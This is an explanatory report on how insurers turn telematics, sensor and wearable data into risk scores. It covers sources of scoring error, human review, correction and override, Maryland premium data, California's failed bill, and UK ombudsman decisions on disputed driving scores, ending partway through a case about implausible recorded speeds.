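# Human override and audit trails in insurance risk scoring from telematics, sensor and behavioural data

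## How do driving, sensor and behavioural data become an insurance score?

An insurance risk score is a number that an insurer computes from data about a person to estimate or rank the losses it expects from insuring them. Motor insurers have long based these scores on facts such as age, type of car and past claims. Since the early 2000s, some have added telematics, which is data on vehicle use and driving collected by a fitted box, a phone app or the car's own systems. Policies whose price depends on this data are called usage-based insurance. Home insurers can similarly use data from alarms and other sensors, and life and health insurers can use data from wearable devices.

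A score can lead to an adverse decision, which is a refusal, a higher premium, a lost discount or a cancellation. Someone who thinks the result is wrong can challenge it by asking the insurer to reconsider the score, its inputs or the decision. For the challenge to have any effect, someone must have the authority to depart from the computed result. That person also needs an audit trail, the linked records that let an independent person follow the decision from raw data to outcome.

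### What insurers decide with a score

Underwriting is the decision whether to insure someone, and on what terms. Pricing sets the premium, at the start or at renewal. Insurers make mid-term decisions while the policy is running. Telematics differs most from older kinds of data at this stage, because new evidence keeps arriving after the customer has signed.

How much a bad score costs depends on the contract. Cappelletti's *Usage-Based Insurance and Telematics* (2025), a study note for actuaries with text from 2016, lists American programmes that gave a small discount for enrolling (5%, for example) and another after thirty days to twelve months of driving data. Most new programmes at that time could only lower the price. Under General Accident's *Car insurance* help pages of January 2026, the premium stays fixed during the policy period and the driving scores become one factor at renewal.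 Other British contracts are harsher. The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms. In its 2024 decision *DRN-4455897*, the firm could adjust the premium every month. In another of its decisions, *DRN-5693495*, the insurer Accredited asked a driver for another £858 after her score fell, then told her it would cancel the policy.

### Where the data come from

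In Cappelletti's comparison, a professionally fitted box is the hardest device to tamper with and gives the most reliable data, but it costs the most. A dongle that the customer plugs into the car's diagnostic port is cheaper, but the customer can also unplug it. A phone app is the cheapest option. The phone's accelerometer, which measures changes in speed, is less accurate than one in a fixed device because the phone keeps changing position. Cars with built-in systems need no extra hardware, though Cappelletti warns that manufacturers may not record the same data or calibrate it the same way.

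The device also determines what data the insurer can collect. A diagnostic-port device measures the vehicle, while a phone can also detect that someone touched its screen. *Telematics in Auto Insurance*, an undated presentation by Madden, chief scientist of the vendor Cambridge Mobile Telematics, describes a third arrangement in which a small Bluetooth tag on the windscreen signals to the app that the phone is in the insured car. The tag records driving even when the phone is absent.

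Some insurers collect no driving data themselves and buy a finished driving score from a score supplier, an outside company that provides driving data, a scoring model or the score itself. *Bumps in the Telematics Road* (Actuarial Review, 2024) names LexisNexis, Verisk and Arity as score suppliers; Arity gathers data through partner apps such as Life360 and GasBuddy. A driver may therefore have a score before asking any insurer for a quote.

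Home sensors and wearables also supply data for insurance scores. An alarm or leak detector records data about a building, and therefore about everyone who lives there, while a wristband records data about its wearer. *Synthetic Dataset Generation of Driver Telematics* (So, Boucher and Valdez, 2021) notes that remotely monitored home alarms can cut the cost of homeowners' insurance drastically. These data don't need to be matched to a map of roads, but somebody must still decide which readings count as an event and how an event affects the price. Behavioural records from outside the insured activity, such as a credit score, usually enter the calculation ready-made.

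### From raw signal to cancelled policy

In an invented example, a driver's insurer collects data through a phone app that records acceleration ten times a second. *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency–Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (Lee, Badescu and Lin, 2026) analyses data recorded at the same rate. A ten-minute trip produces 6,000 acceleration readings, and the phone also records satellite positions and its own rotation.

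The next step is **cleaning** the data. The phone may be lying at any angle, so software has to work out which direction is forward before it can tell braking from cornering. It also has to decide whether the trip was by car and who was driving. In the Actuarial Review article, the insurer's app sometimes logged the author's husband as driving while his aeroplane was on the runway.

**Map matching** then assigns the positions to a road and attaches that road's speed limit, so a wrong road or an outdated limit can make lawful driving look like speeding. Detecting hard braking doesn't require a map, and in Madden's outline the software extracts risky events before it matches the trip to a map.

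**An event** is a single occurrence that the system infers from the data, such as speeding or harsh braking. Someone has to choose how hard braking must be to count as harsh. Madden tested his company's braking detection on events above 0.3 g, a loss of about 11 km/h in one second. The dataset of So and colleagues counts sudden braking at several thresholds from 6 to 14 mph per second (roughly 0.27 to 0.64 g). A driver could have dozens of harsh-braking events at the lowest threshold and none at the highest.

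Lee and colleagues show how much this choice can matter by comparing two motorway trips by one driver, who drove normally on one and acted drowsy on the other. Counting every reading beyond a single braking threshold gave 41 for the normal trip and 31 for the drowsy one, so the drowsy trip looked safer. When they grouped the readings by how extreme they were, the drowsy trip had seven in the most extreme group and the normal trip had none. They tested only six drivers over 40 trips, too few to estimate how often an insurer's method would make this mistake, but the comparison does show that the events behind a score depend partly on a design decision.

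**A trip score** condenses the events of one journey into a number, often out of 100. Insurers base it on different factors. Marshmallow's *How is your driving score calculated?* lists only braking, phone use and speeding. In Admiral's *Understanding your Littlebox driving feedback*, driving between 10pm and 4am also lowers the score, however carefully the person drives. General Accident's *How is my driving score calculated?* includes road type, but the company's January 2026 notice removes road type and adds fatigue, so the same journey could score differently before and after the change. Consumer Reports compared ten American insurers and found many of the details missing from the material customers routinely receive.

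**The cumulative score** combines many trips. Sonnet, a Canadian insurer, uses every trip from the last 90 days. Madden found that the same drivers' scores correlated above about 95% between periods less than six weeks apart, and below 90% once the gap passed 10 to 13 weeks. This favours using recent data, but one bad evening weighs more in a short window. Because the score is an average, drivers can also dilute old trips with new ones. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5616616*, the ombudsman cautioned Hastings, a motor insurance brand, against giving customers the impression that they should make extra journeys to raise their score.

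Insurers seldom publish the weights. The Financial Ombudsman Service asks firms for them when it investigates but, according to its *Telematics (black box) vehicle insurance*, does not share them with the customer because they may be commercially sensitive. The figures below for the driver with the phone app are therefore invented.

| Component | Weight | Component score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
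| Speed | 40% | 45 | 18.0 |
| Braking | 20% | 60 | 12.0 |
| Phone use | 20% | 75 | 15.0 |
| Time of day | 10% | 65 | 6.5 |
| Cornering | 10% | 70 | 7.0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **58.5** |

In this invented policy, a score below 60 leads to cancellation, and the driver is 1.5 points short. Under these weights, the driver would reach 60 if the speed component rose by 3.75 points or the cornering component by 15. A small error in the speed component can therefore lead to cancellation, while an error of the same size in the cornering component would barely change the score.

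Real formulas can behave quite differently from the invented example. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4987927*, a driver had a speeding score of 100 around the time of the disputed journey, yet his driving score fell below 30 and stayed there. With the invented weights, 100 for speed would alone contribute 40 points, so the insurer, Advantage, must have combined the components in another way or over other periods.

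**The adverse decision** is the last step. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5716945* describes a complete example from 2024. A new driver, Mr S, paid Advantage £3,361.65 for a policy that required a score above 30. The app showed him a result for every trip and an overall score out of 100. On 3 November it recorded taps on his phone during a journey, one of them at the same time as hard cornering. Two days later Advantage told him it would cancel the policy. His overall score since July was 27.3. He said he used the phone in the car only for music, and appealed without success to Advantage and then to the ombudsman.

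An insurer can cancel a policy for specific driving events, whatever the driver's overall score. The policy terms in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5324721* allowed Advantage to cancel if the score fell below 30 or, separately, if the driver went 30 mph over the limit more than once. Ticker warns in *Why could my policy be cancelled for speeding* that a customer with a good feedback score may still lose the policy for extreme or repeated speeding. A reviewer therefore has to establish first which rule the insurer applied, because recalculating the score would not help a driver whose policy was cancelled for two speeding events.

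### The claim-frequency model

The 0–100 score is the number that customers see. Behind the price there is usually another one, a prediction of how many claims a policyholder will make. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) takes as its baseline the standard actuarial tool for this, a Poisson generalised linear model, and fits it to data with 35,976 claims among 676,782 policies. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of zero, one, two or more occurrences of something rare when one knows the average. The model ties that average to the characteristics of the policyholder:

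log(expected claims) = log(exposure) + b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + …

Exposure is the time the policy was in force, in years. Each x is a characteristic, such as the age of the car, or a yes-or-no variable that equals 1 if the driver had an extreme braking event. Each b is a coefficient, which the fitting procedure chooses to make the observed claims as probable as possible. The exposure term's coefficient is fixed rather than estimated. For instance, *Joint Distributional Copula Regression for Insurance Claim Frequency and Severity via Boosting* (So and Zhang, 2026) sets it to one. Other things equal, half a year of cover then means half as many expected claims.

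Because the left side is a logarithm, the terms that add up on the right become multipliers once one undoes it:

expected claims = exposure × e^b0 × e^(b1x1) × e^(b2x2) × …

Suppose the coefficient for extreme braking is 0.2. Since e^0.2 is about 1.22, a driver with such an event has an expected claim count about 22% higher than an otherwise identical driver without one. If the driver without one is expected to make 0.10 claims a year, the driver with one is expected to make 0.122. Because the effect is proportional, the same coefficient adds more expected claims, and normally more money, for a driver who is already high-risk for other reasons.

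So and colleagues generated a public dataset of 100,000 artificial policies, with 52 variables each, that imitate a Canadian insurer's policies between 2013 and 2016. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, prepared data on 98,058 of these synthetic policyholders and fitted a Poisson model with nine features. Six of the features do not measure driving: length of cover, age, sex, age of the car, credit score, and whether the person lives in a rural or an urban region. The other three are the driver's rush-hour pattern and whether the driver had an extreme acceleration event or an extreme braking event. A driver's "telematics" price may therefore be higher partly because of their credit score.

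The two researchers were studying counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change would lower their price. One driver in their test data had mostly evening rush-hour trips and at least one event of each extreme kind. The model predicted 0.22 claims a year for this driver, higher than for about 99.9% of the test sample. Without the acceleration event, the prediction fell to 0.18. The ratio is about 1.22, so the coefficient for that event must be near 0.2, allowing for rounding. The researchers stress that such figures describe the fitted model and do not establish that the behaviour causes claims.

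The prediction is also weak evidence of what will happen in any single year. Even for one of the riskiest drivers in the sample, with an average of 0.22 claims a year, the Poisson formula gives an 80% chance of no claim (e^−0.22). Neither a policyholder nor an insurer can therefore use one year's claims to show whether the prediction was right. A challenge to the inputs is more likely to succeed, because they are either right or wrong.

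The same data can also lead to different models. So and Zhang gave their procedure 27 candidate features from the same synthetic policies, and it kept two for modelling the number of claims: total miles and a braking index. Mileage accounted for over 90% of the updates to that part of the model. The nine-feature model leaves mileage out. The two models could easily rank the same drivers differently without either containing an error.

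Unlike a high prediction, a high customer score is good. The two also measure different things. The prediction is in claims per year and can be compared with the claims that a large group goes on to make. A score of 58.5 has no unit, and its meaning depends entirely on the insurer's formula and threshold. The two may be connected. Co-op's *What safer driving discounts do I get* lists the app score as one of many factors that can raise or lower the renewal price, so correcting the score may change the premium very little.

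### Where a person can step in

Human review means a person examines an individual case, whether or not the result changes. Correction means fixing a wrong input, after which the system recalculates the score. An override means a person decides to depart from the score or from the consequence the system attached to it.

| Stage | What a person can do | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal and cleaning | Exclude data from a faulty device, or a flight logged as a drive | Correction |
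| Map matching | Put the car on the right road, or replace a wrong speed limit | Correction |
| Event | Remove an event that did not happen | Correction |
| Trip and cumulative score | Set aside a score that misrepresents the driving | Override |
| Threshold and decision | Keep the policy or the old premium despite the score | Override |

If the app put the invented driver on the wrong road, a reviewer corrects the road and a new score replaces the 58.5. If the driver did speed, but on the way to hospital in an emergency, the data need no correction and the 58.5 stands, so only an override can save the policy. The reviewer should then record a rationale, meaning reasons tied to the evidence. Staff can also intervene by changing a weight or a threshold, but this alters the treatment of every customer without anyone reviewing this driver's case.

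An insurer may offer one of these and withhold another. Ticker treats a speeding cancellation as final unless evidence proves that the driver or a named driver was not responsible, or that the speed limit was incorrect. The second ground is a correction and the first usually is, so neither explicitly covers speeding on the trip to hospital. Ticker will look at other evidence but does not guarantee that it will overturn the decision, so the customer may get only a review.

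The monthly-adjustment case from 2024 shows the difference between review, correction and override more clearly. Dr A's acceleration score had been zero since 17 January 2023. His broker, IGO4, had the data checked, reported no anomalies and let the cancellation stand. This was a review without a correction or an override. The Financial Ombudsman Service found that IGO4 had never adequately explained the zero. Although nobody had recalculated the score, the Service ordered IGO4 to remove any cancellation marker, cover the difference in premium if the insurer could not refund it, and pay £200.

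## Why do these data raise the stakes of a wrong score?

A zero for acceleration, like Dr A's, could mean that the driver accelerated harshly on every trip, that the device was faulty or that someone else was driving. Each explanation calls for different evidence and a different remedy. A driving score can be wrong because the measurements or reference data are wrong, the data describe the wrong person, context is missing, or the inference from driving to claims is weak.

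### Five ways a score can be wrong

A measurement is wrong when it doesn't match what the car did. Satellite-based positions drift, particularly between tall buildings, where signals bounce off walls before reaching the phone. If software works out speed from successive positions, a false jump of 10 metres in one second can add 36 km/h to the car's apparent speed. Good software discards impossible jumps, but it may record a smaller error as speeding.

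Whole trips can also go missing. In interviews for TRL's *Driver2020 Report D3*, new drivers who tried a telematics app in a British government trial described an app that stopped recording and a weekly score of zero, as if they had logged nothing. One driver, who also had an insurer's black box, thought she was getting different feedback from the two apps. The interviews cannot show how common these faults are. Lost trips matter even when the score doesn't drop to zero. Suppose a driver scores 80 on nine trips and 20 on one, an average of 74. If the app loses five of the good trips, the average falls to 68.

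An accurate measurement can still produce a wrong score if the reference data are wrong. For example, if the map has an outdated speed limit for the road a driver takes to work, the system records the same false speeding event every morning, and it makes the same error for every other customer who uses that road. This error doesn't average out over many trips, as satellite drift tends to because it is partly random.

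The data may also belong to the wrong person. A phone app may record a trip that the phone's owner took as a passenger. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025), based on answers from 16 insurers with telematics programmes, gives this as an example of a trip that the policyholder has to find and correct in the app. A box fitted to the car records everyone who drives it. Most of the insurers average the scores of all drivers on a policy and give unmonitored drivers a neutral score, so one wrongly attributed trip can change the price for a whole household.

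A sensor can correctly record that a driver braked hard but miss the reason, such as a child running into the road, that made it good driving. In *Watch Where You're Going*, Heller and DeLong (2021) of the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, argue that regulators should be able to test whether hard braking is a sign of risky driving or of alert accident avoidance. It could be both, since a driver who brakes hard every day may be following too closely, but a single hard stop may have prevented a crash.

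An inference is weak when the event it relies on is real but is poor evidence of whether the driver will make a claim. In the earlier braking example, the Poisson formula implies that about 115 of every 1,000 drivers with an extreme event would claim at least once in the year, compared with 95 without one. That difference may justify a somewhat higher price for the group, but it is a much weaker reason to cancel one driver's policy, since about 885 of every 1,000 drivers with an extreme event would make no claim that year.

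Insurers can also mistake chance for a pattern. *Data Mining of Telematics Data* (2023) points out that driving data are abundant but claims are rare. An analyst who tests 100 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance level should expect about five to look related to claims. Heller and DeLong suspect that mileage, a well-established predictor, can hide components of a score that contribute nothing, and they want insurers to justify each component separately. In the British trial, Helman and Weekley's *Driver2020* (2024) estimates that, for an 18-year-old man who passed his test before the pandemic, driving 5,000 miles rather than 2,500 in the first year raised the probability of a collision from 0.176 to 0.226. A score that includes mileage could therefore predict collisions even if its cornering component added nothing.

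Night driving is a harder case because inferring higher risk from it may be sound on average. Helman and Weekley list night driving among the situations in which young, new drivers are at particular risk of injury collisions. But Heller and DeLong warn that penalising it could make night-shift workers pay more however safely they drive. An insurer that knows only the hour can't distinguish a nurse driving home from work at 3am from a teenager driving home from a party.

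| Failure | What could show it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong measurement | Dashcam footage, or a second device's record of the trip | Correction |
| Wrong reference data | A dated photograph of the speed-limit sign | Correction |
| Wrong person | A work rota, or a ticket for the bus | Correction |
| Missing context | Dashcam footage, or a hospital record | Override |
| Weak inference | Claims data from many drivers | A change to the model, or an override |

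A driver can supply most of this evidence, but not the claims data. A driver who objects that night driving is a weak indicator of her own risk cannot prove it from her own trips, and has to rely on the insurer or a regulator to test the model.

### Home sensors and wearables

Data from homes and wristbands can fail in the same ways, as in these hypothetical cases. A leak detector with a flat battery records nothing, and an insurer might take the missing data to mean there were no leaks. If an installer registers a bathroom's humidity sensor as being in the living room, every shower looks like a damp problem. A door sensor can't distinguish the policyholder from a lodger or a carer. If nobody set the alarm for a week, the household may have been careless, or someone may have been at home with flu. Frequent absences, even if correctly recorded, may mean little for the risk of burglary if a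 neighbour looks in every day.

Life and health insurers that reward activity would face similar problems. A wristband with a loose strap can lose the wearer's pulse, and a wrong age in the profile produces the wrong target heart rate. If the wearer lends the band to a more active relative, the error favours the wearer. Activity may drop after an operation. Step counts undervalue cycling and are close to meaningless for someone who uses a wheelchair.

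Gaps in the data are harder to interpret for a wearable than for a car. A car with no recorded trips has probably stayed parked, but people may take a wristband off because they are ill, it irritates their skin or they forgot to charge it. An insurer that counts every gap as inactivity would penalise all of these people.

### How telematics differs from older rating factors

Traditional rating factors change slowly, and customers usually know what they are. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bill that would have allowed insurers to track driving habits dies* (2026), California is the only American state that bars insurers from using telematics to set personal car insurance rates, and a driver's safety record there comes from official points for moving violations and at-fault accidents. Most drivers get few tickets, know about each one and can contest it in court. A phone app can record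 dozens of events in one journey without the driver noticing any of them.

Some of the recorded items are also classifications that someone had to define. The Maryland regulator's list of more than forty kinds of data includes speed, altitude and battery level, but also "unsafe following", "aggressive turning" and "distracted driving". A driver may remember roughly how fast she was going, but to check whether a turn was aggressive, she would need the definition and the sensor readings.

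A driver who checks her trips only after receiving notice of a premium increase may be too late to correct them. Maryland generally requires insurers to give written notice at least 45 days before the increase, but the trips behind it may be months old by then, and many insurers accept corrections only within a short period. The Maryland Insurance Administration (2026) told state senators that it receives numerous complaints from policyholders who do not understand or agree with the reasons for their premium changes. It was testifying in support of parts of a bill that would require insurers to set up a process for contesting the data.

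Insurers that collect data continuously do not always rescore continuously. Thirteen of the 16 Maryland insurers assess the data at renewal, and many of them then keep the result constant unless the customer asks for new monitoring. Twelve use a "test drive", in which they collect data at the start of the policy to set the price. One insurer never changes its initial rating and does not let customers ask for new monitoring. Under such a programme, an error in a short stretch of data could affect the price for as long as the customer stays, whereas it would drop out of a rolling 90-day score within three months.

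All 16 insurers described their telematics processes as fully automated. Many regularly audit their data and systems and use algorithms to look for anomalies, which can catch a faulty device. These checks are less likely to catch a plausible trip by the wrong driver, and they do not replace a person's review of the individual case.

The consequences also depend on what the insurer may do with the score. Many of the Maryland insurers told the regulator that they use telematics only to set prices, but under some of the British policies described earlier, a low score or a few speeding events can end the cover partway through the year. A cancellation also affects later applications, because British insurers commonly ask whether an insurer has ever cancelled the applicant's cover. An untrue answer can give the new insurer grounds to refuse a claim. A driver who answers truthfully may get higher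 quotes, or none, from companies that never saw the driving data and cannot tell that the score was wrong. Removing any cancellation marker may therefore have been worth more to Dr A than the £200.

### What happened to premiums in Maryland

CalMatters' *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data* cites the Consumer Federation of America as saying that Maryland's survey was the first research by a state insurance regulator into the effects of telematics. The regulator surveyed 18 insurers with 80.9% of the state's car insurance market. Two had no telematics programme. The other 16 had 303,845 policies enrolled in 2023, or 13.23% of their policies in force. The price results cover only 263,703 policies because they exclude programmes that never change the premium at renewal.

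| Effect of the telematics factor at renewal, 2023 | Policies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 82,170 | 31.2% |
| Increase | 62,233 | 23.6% |
| No change | 119,300 | 45.2% |

These percentages are shares of policies, and one policy can cover several drivers, so news reports on the California bill were wrong to repeat them as shares of drivers. They also reflect only the telematics factor's effect on the price. If a better driving score cut the price by $50 while general premium increases added $80, the policy counts as a decrease although the customer paid $30 more. The Maryland Insurance Administration acknowledges that the share with no change is too high, because some policies enrolled in 2023 did not come up for renewal until 2024. The figures also omit customers who left the programme or cancelled their policy during the year, and these may well include people who were unhappy with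 their scores.

The regulator concluded that a policyholder had only about a 31.16% chance of a premium decrease "due to their enrollment". The survey can't quite support that, because it didn't compare premiums with what the same customers would have paid without telematics. A customer who loses part of an enrolment discount at renewal could be recorded as having a premium increase and still pay less than an unmonitored driver. In a comment letter, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) went further, reading the report as concluding that insurers' claims of benefits were exaggerated or at least incomplete. The report concludes more modestly that enrolling carries a risk of a higher premium.

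None of the figures measures error. An increase may be correct for someone who speeds every day, and a decrease may be wrong because the app missed the worst trips. An unchanged premium can hide errors that cancel out or are too small to change the customer's price band. To estimate an error rate, someone would have to take a random sample of scores, check the trips against independent evidence, recalculate the scores and count how many prices would change.

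### The case for measuring conduct

Supporters of telematics argue that it lets insurers judge people by how they drive, rather than by their resemblance to others in age, address and credit history. Assemblymember Tina McKinnor, who wrote the California bill, said in CBS News' *California bill would let insurers monitor driving data for discounts* that two people who drive the same way should be charged the same way, whatever their ZIP code. Telematics can also show that a driver with an old speeding conviction has since slowed down, which a record of past violations cannot do.

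Some evidence suggests that driving data can replace older factors. *Cost-sensitive Multi-class AdaBoost for Understanding Driving Behavior with Telematics* (2020) compared a model using 10 traditional variables with one using 49 traditional and telematics variables. The larger model predicted accident frequency better, and gender had little effect in it, possibly because gender normally stands in for differences in driving that telematics measures directly. *Telematics Combined Actuarial Neural Networks for Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Claim Count Data* (2023) also presents telematics as an alternative to sensitive risk factors, but as a reason for the research, not a result. It also warns that analysts who choose driving features by hand rely heavily on human judgement and its biases.

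But an insurer can adopt a better model and still keep the old factors. Heller and DeLong found that companies appeared to simply add telematics to pricing systems that still used socio-economic characteristics. The nine-feature model described earlier also combines telematics with credit score. McKinnor's two drivers would pay the same price only if their insurer also stopped using ZIP codes.

Driving data can introduce social differences of their own, as the night-shift example shows. California's insurance department raised this problem in a letter opposing the bill. According to CalMatters, the department wrote that it had documented neutral-looking criteria with unequal effects, such as local voter registration rates that served as a proxy for race or citizenship. To find out whether telematics has such effects, an insurer would have to compare scores and claims across groups. If night-shift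 workers get worse scores but make no more claims than other drivers, the score is unfair to them. If they do make more claims, the question is whether people should pay more for a risk that comes with their job.

Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote California's insurance pricing law, raised a different objection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Want cheaper car insurance*. It argued that motorists with poor records could end up paying less than excellent drivers who refuse tracking, and that the excellent drivers would in effect pay for the discounts. An industry lobbyist answered that insurers could keep the two groups in separate risk pools. The savings can pay for the discounts if monitored drivers make fewer claims. But if drivers get a discount for agreeing to be tracked, the money has to come from somewhere else, possibly from people who value their privacy. Heller and DeLong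 therefore want discounts to depend on measured safety, not participation.

The bill failed in the legislature around the start of September 2026. McKinnor plans to try again next year, through either legislation or insurance department regulations.

### Whether monitoring makes driving safer

Telematics could also reduce the number of crashes, which would benefit people who never see a score. This is hard to test with insurers' records, because careful drivers may be more willing to accept monitoring and would crash less anyway. The Department for Transport's *Provision of telematics research*, a review of earlier studies, called the evidence on young drivers' accidents inconclusive, both for this reason and because studies lacked control groups.

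The British government then paid for a randomised trial. Weekley, Helman and colleagues (2024), in *Driver2020*, offered a telematics app to one group of drivers aged 17 to 24 who had just passed their test, and compared the 2,234 who supplied complete data with 2,258 who had received no offer. The two groups reported averages of 0.041 and 0.039 collisions per 1,000 miles over their first year, which was not a significant difference.

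The trial is good evidence that offering young drivers a voluntary app does little, but much weaker evidence about telematics insurance. Engagement with its five interventions ranged from only 3% to 16%, and a driver with a bad score lost a reward such as a coffee voucher, not her insurance. Drivers who logged at least one journey reported a more careless style than the control group, though Helman and Weekley note that the app's feedback may simply have made them more aware of their mistakes.

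Other trials found changes in behaviour. SIRA's *NSW Young Drivers Telematics Trial*, in New South Wales, Australia, drew on more than 1.8 million km of driving and reported an overall positive effect on young drivers. *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* describes a randomised trial among a large car insurer's customers. Drivers who saw a weekly comparison with others and could earn a reward at the end reduced their handheld phone use by 15%. The reduction was 21% when rewards were more frequent and drivers stood to lose them, but the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant. Neither feedback alone nor the delayed reward alone had an effect. This may help to explain the British result, since the incentives there were small and few drivers saw the feedback. The trial did not show how many crashes, if any, the reduction in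 phone use prevented.

The funding of such research became an issue in California. According to CalMatters, a road-safety campaigner who testified for the bill cited two studies in which financial rewards improved driving. The insurance industry had backed both, and none of the supporters who testified mentioned an independent study. Industry involvement is hard to avoid because insurers and their suppliers hold the data and have the customers. For example, *Incentive-Based Telematics and Driver Safety* (Kontaxi, Sideris and colleagues, 2025) has four authors, two of whom worked for the company whose app the study used.

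That connection is a reason to look closely at the design, but it doesn't make a result false. Kontaxi and colleagues observed 86 drivers, first with feedback and then with rewards added. If driving improved in the second phase, the cause might be the rewards, the season or the drivers' growing familiarity with the app. Random assignment deals with that problem whoever pays for the study, but a sponsor could still publish only the favourable trials, so an independent researcher would also need access to the unpublished results.

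## What do disputed telematics cases show?

When a British driver disputes a score and the insurer won't change it, the driver can take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. Its published decisions are among the few public accounts of an outsider comparing an insurer's trip data with the driver's version of events.

### How the ombudsman examines a score

The insurer has the first chance to put things right and should reply within eight weeks. If the driver is still unhappy, an investigator at the Service gives an opinion, and an ombudsman decides the case if either side rejects it. When the two sides disagree about what happened, the ombudsman decides which version is more likely, so the driver doesn't have to prove that the device was faulty and the insurer doesn't have to rule out every possible fault.

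The Financial Ombudsman Service expects the insurer to supply the full policy terms, its records of contact with the customer and the driving data, including both trip and cumulative scores. The trip data show what the device recorded on a particular journey, and the cumulative scores show how much that journey changed the total. The service also needs the insurer's confidential weights to work out whether one disputed event was enough to push a driver below the minimum score.

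The accuracy checks depend on the complaint. If a driver disputes a speeding event, the Service may ask the insurer to check that the system applied the right speed limit and that the car wasn't on a nearby road with a higher one. A braking score builds up over many trips, so the Service looks at the data over time to judge whether the system is working. For example, a braking score that fell sharply on the day somebody refitted the box would suggest a fault in the installation.

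An insurer can lose a case even if all its data are accurate. To justify a cancellation, it must show that the policy terms allow it and that the customer had a reasonable chance to improve. For a premium increase during the policy, the Service also checks that the insurer explained the rules clearly before the customer bought the policy.

### Miss W's borderline score

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5948973*, Miss W had a policy with Advantage that required a telematics device in her car and an app that showed her a daily score. Advantage could cancel the policy if her score fell below a minimum or if she had more than one excessive speeding event, which its customer information described as driving more than 30 mph over the limit. When her score fell below the minimum, the first message she received about it was an emailed notice that Advantage would cancel her policy. Advantage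 then cancelled it without giving her a chance to improve.

Mr W complained on Miss W's behalf. The investigator first sided with her, then changed position when Advantage pointed out more than one excessive speeding event. Mr W answered with evidence that two of the events were on a road where the signed speed limit differed from the one in Advantage's system. The investigator sent this to Advantage and got no reply, so the case went to an ombudsman.

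Advantage responded after the ombudsman said he was likely to find against it. It could not say whether it would have cancelled the policy without the events on that road, but it said her score was still very low compared with most customers using the app. It argued that she could have disputed the events in the app when they appeared. It would then have considered removing them, though a trip with other events would have stayed in the score. Advantage also pointed to some "hidden" trips, which it treated as a significant risk because they meant the recorded drives did not give an accurate score.

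Mr W had complained of two speeding events, and the ombudsman discounted one, on the road with the wrong signs. Because Miss W's score was only just below the minimum, he found it most likely that she would have stayed above it without that event. He added that an emergency stop and a tyre blowout, which the system had recorded as harsh braking, should not have counted either, though removing them might have raised the score only marginally. The decision contains no recalculated score, and the ombudsman did not need one because the margin was so small. If Miss W had been 20 points short, the same evidence about the signs would probably not have changed the outcome.

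Removing the blowout is a correction, but setting aside the emergency stop is closer to an override because the braking was real. The speeding event is harder to classify because the ombudsman's wording suggests that the signs were wrong, in which case Advantage's speed-limit data may have been right. He still thought it unfair to count the event, which is reasonable because a driver can only follow the signs she sees.

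He also refused to hold the hidden trips against her, because they presumably came from problems with the app and the satellite signal. Other insurers have drawn harsher conclusions from a poor signal. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5753505*, the insurer Haven concluded, without first asking the driver any questions, that he had tampered with his device or blocked its signal, and told him that his details would go on an insurance fraud register.

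Miss W seems to have broken the speed limit by around 20 mph on some occasions, and the ombudsman wrote that he might well have sided with Advantage if its information had not set the threshold at 30 mph over the limit. Advantage had not shown that she exceeded that threshold more than once. According to Mr W, the app had not notified her of any excessive speeding event, so she could not dispute one at the time. She won partly because one event was wrong and partly because Advantage tried to rely on a stricter rule than the one it had given her.

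The remedy had to deal with the cancellation as well as the score. The Financial Ombudsman Service ordered Advantage to refund everything Miss W had paid beyond the cost of her time on cover, pay her £300 for distress and inconvenience, and remove the cancellation from its records or mark it as a mistake. Advantage also had to email her confirmation that she need not declare the cancellation to other insurers. She had already declared it when buying a new policy. If she replaced that policy with one bought without the declaration, Advantage would have to pay the difference in price for the time she had been on cover, plus any cancellation fee.

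### Speeds the car could not reach

Unlike Miss W, who needed evidence about the road, some drivers have needed only evidence about the car. A case study by the Financial Ombudsman Service describes Maria, who had a good score for her first few months. Her insurer then gave her seven days' notice of cancellation because the system had recorded her driving at 125 mph on a motorway. Her car was an unmodified small hatchback with a top speed of 112 mph, according to evidence from the manufacturer, and the recording was from rush hour. The Service decided that the reading was inaccurate and told the insurer to remove the record of cancellation, pay the increased cost of her new policy and give her £200.

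The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4616852* began with a similar reading. Mr F's insurer, West Bay, cancelled his policy because of March data that included a speed of 115 mph. The manufacturer listed his car's top speed as 99 mph. The device had also recorded 121 and 138 mph in February, and West Bay had discarded the February journeys because the satellite positions had drifted.

The March data had other odd features. On one of the journeys that West Bay relied on, the car supposedly took nearly four hours to cover 36.9 miles. On another day it took more than seven hours to cover 42.4 miles, an average of about 6 mph. The discarded February data contained similar long, slow journeys. Mr F also explained that his recorded position would jump to a different road for a few seconds, so a speed that was lawful on the road he was driving on was treated as speeding on the other.

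Some of the speeds recorded for Mr F's car on 16 March can be checked with arithmetic. The data showed the car going from 25 to 40 mph in 19 seconds, then reaching 50 mph one second later. Gaining 10 mph in one second requires an acceleration of about 4.5 m/s², nearly half that of gravity. At that rate, a car would go from 0 to 60 mph in six seconds. The car had a one-litre engine and had averaged only about 0.35 m/s² over the previous 19 seconds.

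This jump alone would not prove that the data were wrong, because if the device recorded time only in whole seconds, two readings marked one second apart could be almost two seconds apart. The acceleration would then be little more than 2.2 m/s². But the same system had also recorded a speed 16 mph above the car's maximum.

The tracking company insisted that the events were real. The ombudsman replied that neither its assertion nor screenshots of parts of the results were enough to show this. She asked West Bay to show why the March data were reliable when the February data were not. West Bay replied late, with comments from the tracking company that left several of her points unanswered. The comments also showed that satellite drift was still affecting the data in March, including on one of the dates West Bay relied on. No one had told Mr F that West Bay had removed earlier journeys.

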